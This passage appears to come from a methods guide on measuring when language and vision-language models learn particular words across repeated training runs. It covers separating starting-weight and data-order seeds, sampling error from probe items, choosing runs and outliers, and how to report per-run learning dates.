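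The evidence on function words is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that function words varied less across runs than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Chang and colleagues found that function words tended to vary more than expected after accounting for frequency and context. Frequency explains part of the contrast, since function words are usually very common, but not all of it, because Fehlauer and colleagues also reached their conclusion in an analysis that considered several properties at once. The two studies also measured variation differently. Chang and colleagues compared whole learning curves for the word that occurred, while Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities of all possible words at each checkpoint. Neither result justifies assuming that "behind" or "or" will have a stable date in a grounded model.

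### Starting weights, data order and test items

Ordinary repeated runs usually change the starting weights and the data order together, so they can't show which of the two moved a date. To separate them, a researcher can combine several sets of starting weights with several data orders. Here are invented dates, in epochs, for one word in nine runs:

| | Data order A | Data order B | Data order C |
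|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Starting weights 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Starting weights 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Changing the starting weights moves the average date from epoch 5 to epoch 11, while changing the data order moves it only from 7 to 9. In real results, the effects of the weights and the order may depend on each other. For example, the first set of weights could give the earliest date with order A and the latest with order C.

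*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) varies the two seeds independently in this way, for networks trained on physics data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. The two kinds of seed had about the same effect on accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, and no effect on accuracy on data like the training data. The CLEVR probes use unfamiliar templates, so runs can disagree on them even if every run does well on ordinary questions.

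Changing a study's random seed doesn't always change every random part of training. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on vision-language models, reports that its seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the training examples. The paper therefore treats its standard deviations as a lower bound.

A more serious case involves extra Pythia runs meant to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs labelled as differing only in starting weights with runs labelled as differing only in data order, and concluded that data order might matter slightly more. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the earliest checkpoints and found that the released runs in the first group had the same starting weights as the original model. The comparison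 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of starting weights. By the end of training, those runs were still about as far from the original model as runs with a different data order were, so small disturbances during training can also make runs diverge.

In the Pythia runs, the training program shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new data-order seed changes which texts appear together in a sequence as well as when the model trains on them.

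The choice of test items adds variation of its own, because a different sample of scenes would give a slightly different score. Near the threshold, the resulting error in a date is roughly

error in date = error in score / rise in score per epoch.

With 100 independent items, a score of 75% and a rise of 5 points per epoch, the date has a standard error of 4.3 / 5, or about 0.9 epochs. The CLEVR probe for "behind" has 24,380 question-picture pairs, which would reduce this to less than 0.1 epochs if the pairs were independent. They share pictures and descriptions, so they aren't fully independent, but sampling is probably a minor source of error there. However, more questions can't reduce the variation between runs, because they only make the date for one run more precise.

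The analysis should also keep related items together. In one of Bylinina's runs, the picture-based vectors seemed to raise accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the noun with a picture was the right answer and lower it by 4.9 when that noun was the wrong answer, because the model preferred sentences with those nouns. When she scored the two versions of each sentence together, the difference was 0.1 points. A researcher who estimates uncertainty by resampling the probe should resample whole pairs or whole pictures instead of single questions.

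Dates can also differ between items within a single run. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned to copy different sequences at different points in training. The heads that mattered most for two sequences overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, so the model was probably using much of the same mechanism for both. They suggest that it may learn how to copy at one point and when to copy at another. They used a single example for each main result, which makes the jumps clear but doesn't show how much of the variation between runs comes from the ability and how much from the example.

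### What to report

The simplest safeguard is to plot every run's curve, which shows whether the models learned gradually or jumped at different times. With five runs, this takes up no more space than an average with a shaded band. The dates should be listed individually, or as a median and range if there are many. Failed runs should be counted too. *Random Scaling* reports the proportion of runs that succeeded separately from the average score of those runs, so that a few good runs aren't taken to represent all of them.

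Researchers should also decide before training which runs they will analyse. Hill and colleagues averaged the best five of 16 copies, which doesn't estimate how a typical run performs, as averaging five chosen at random would. Fehlauer and colleagues analysed the odd-numbered seeds from 1 to 9. That choice doesn't depend on the results, and it included one of the two failed Pythia runs.

Rules for excluding outliers need enough runs to work. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean, a rule that can work with their ten seeds. With five runs, no result can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme result also increases the standard deviation. A researcher who excludes a run should report the results both with and without it.

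A test of which word models learn first must compare the two words' dates within each run. Suppose the four successful models from the invented case learned "in front of" at epochs 5, 7, 8 and 14, one or two epochs after "behind". The dates for "behind" range from 4 to 12, so treating the two sets of dates as if they came from unrelated models would hide a difference that appears in every successful run. Four runs in the same direction are still weak evidence. If either word were equally likely to come first, all four runs would agree one time in eight, and six runs would have to agree for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

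A short report of this case could read: "We trained five models, using seeds chosen in advance that set both the starting weights and the data order. Four models reached 75% on 'behind', at epochs 4, 5, 6 and 12, and the fifth had not reached it by epoch 25. The median across all five was epoch 6. The first four learned 'behind' before 'in front of', and the fifth learned neither."
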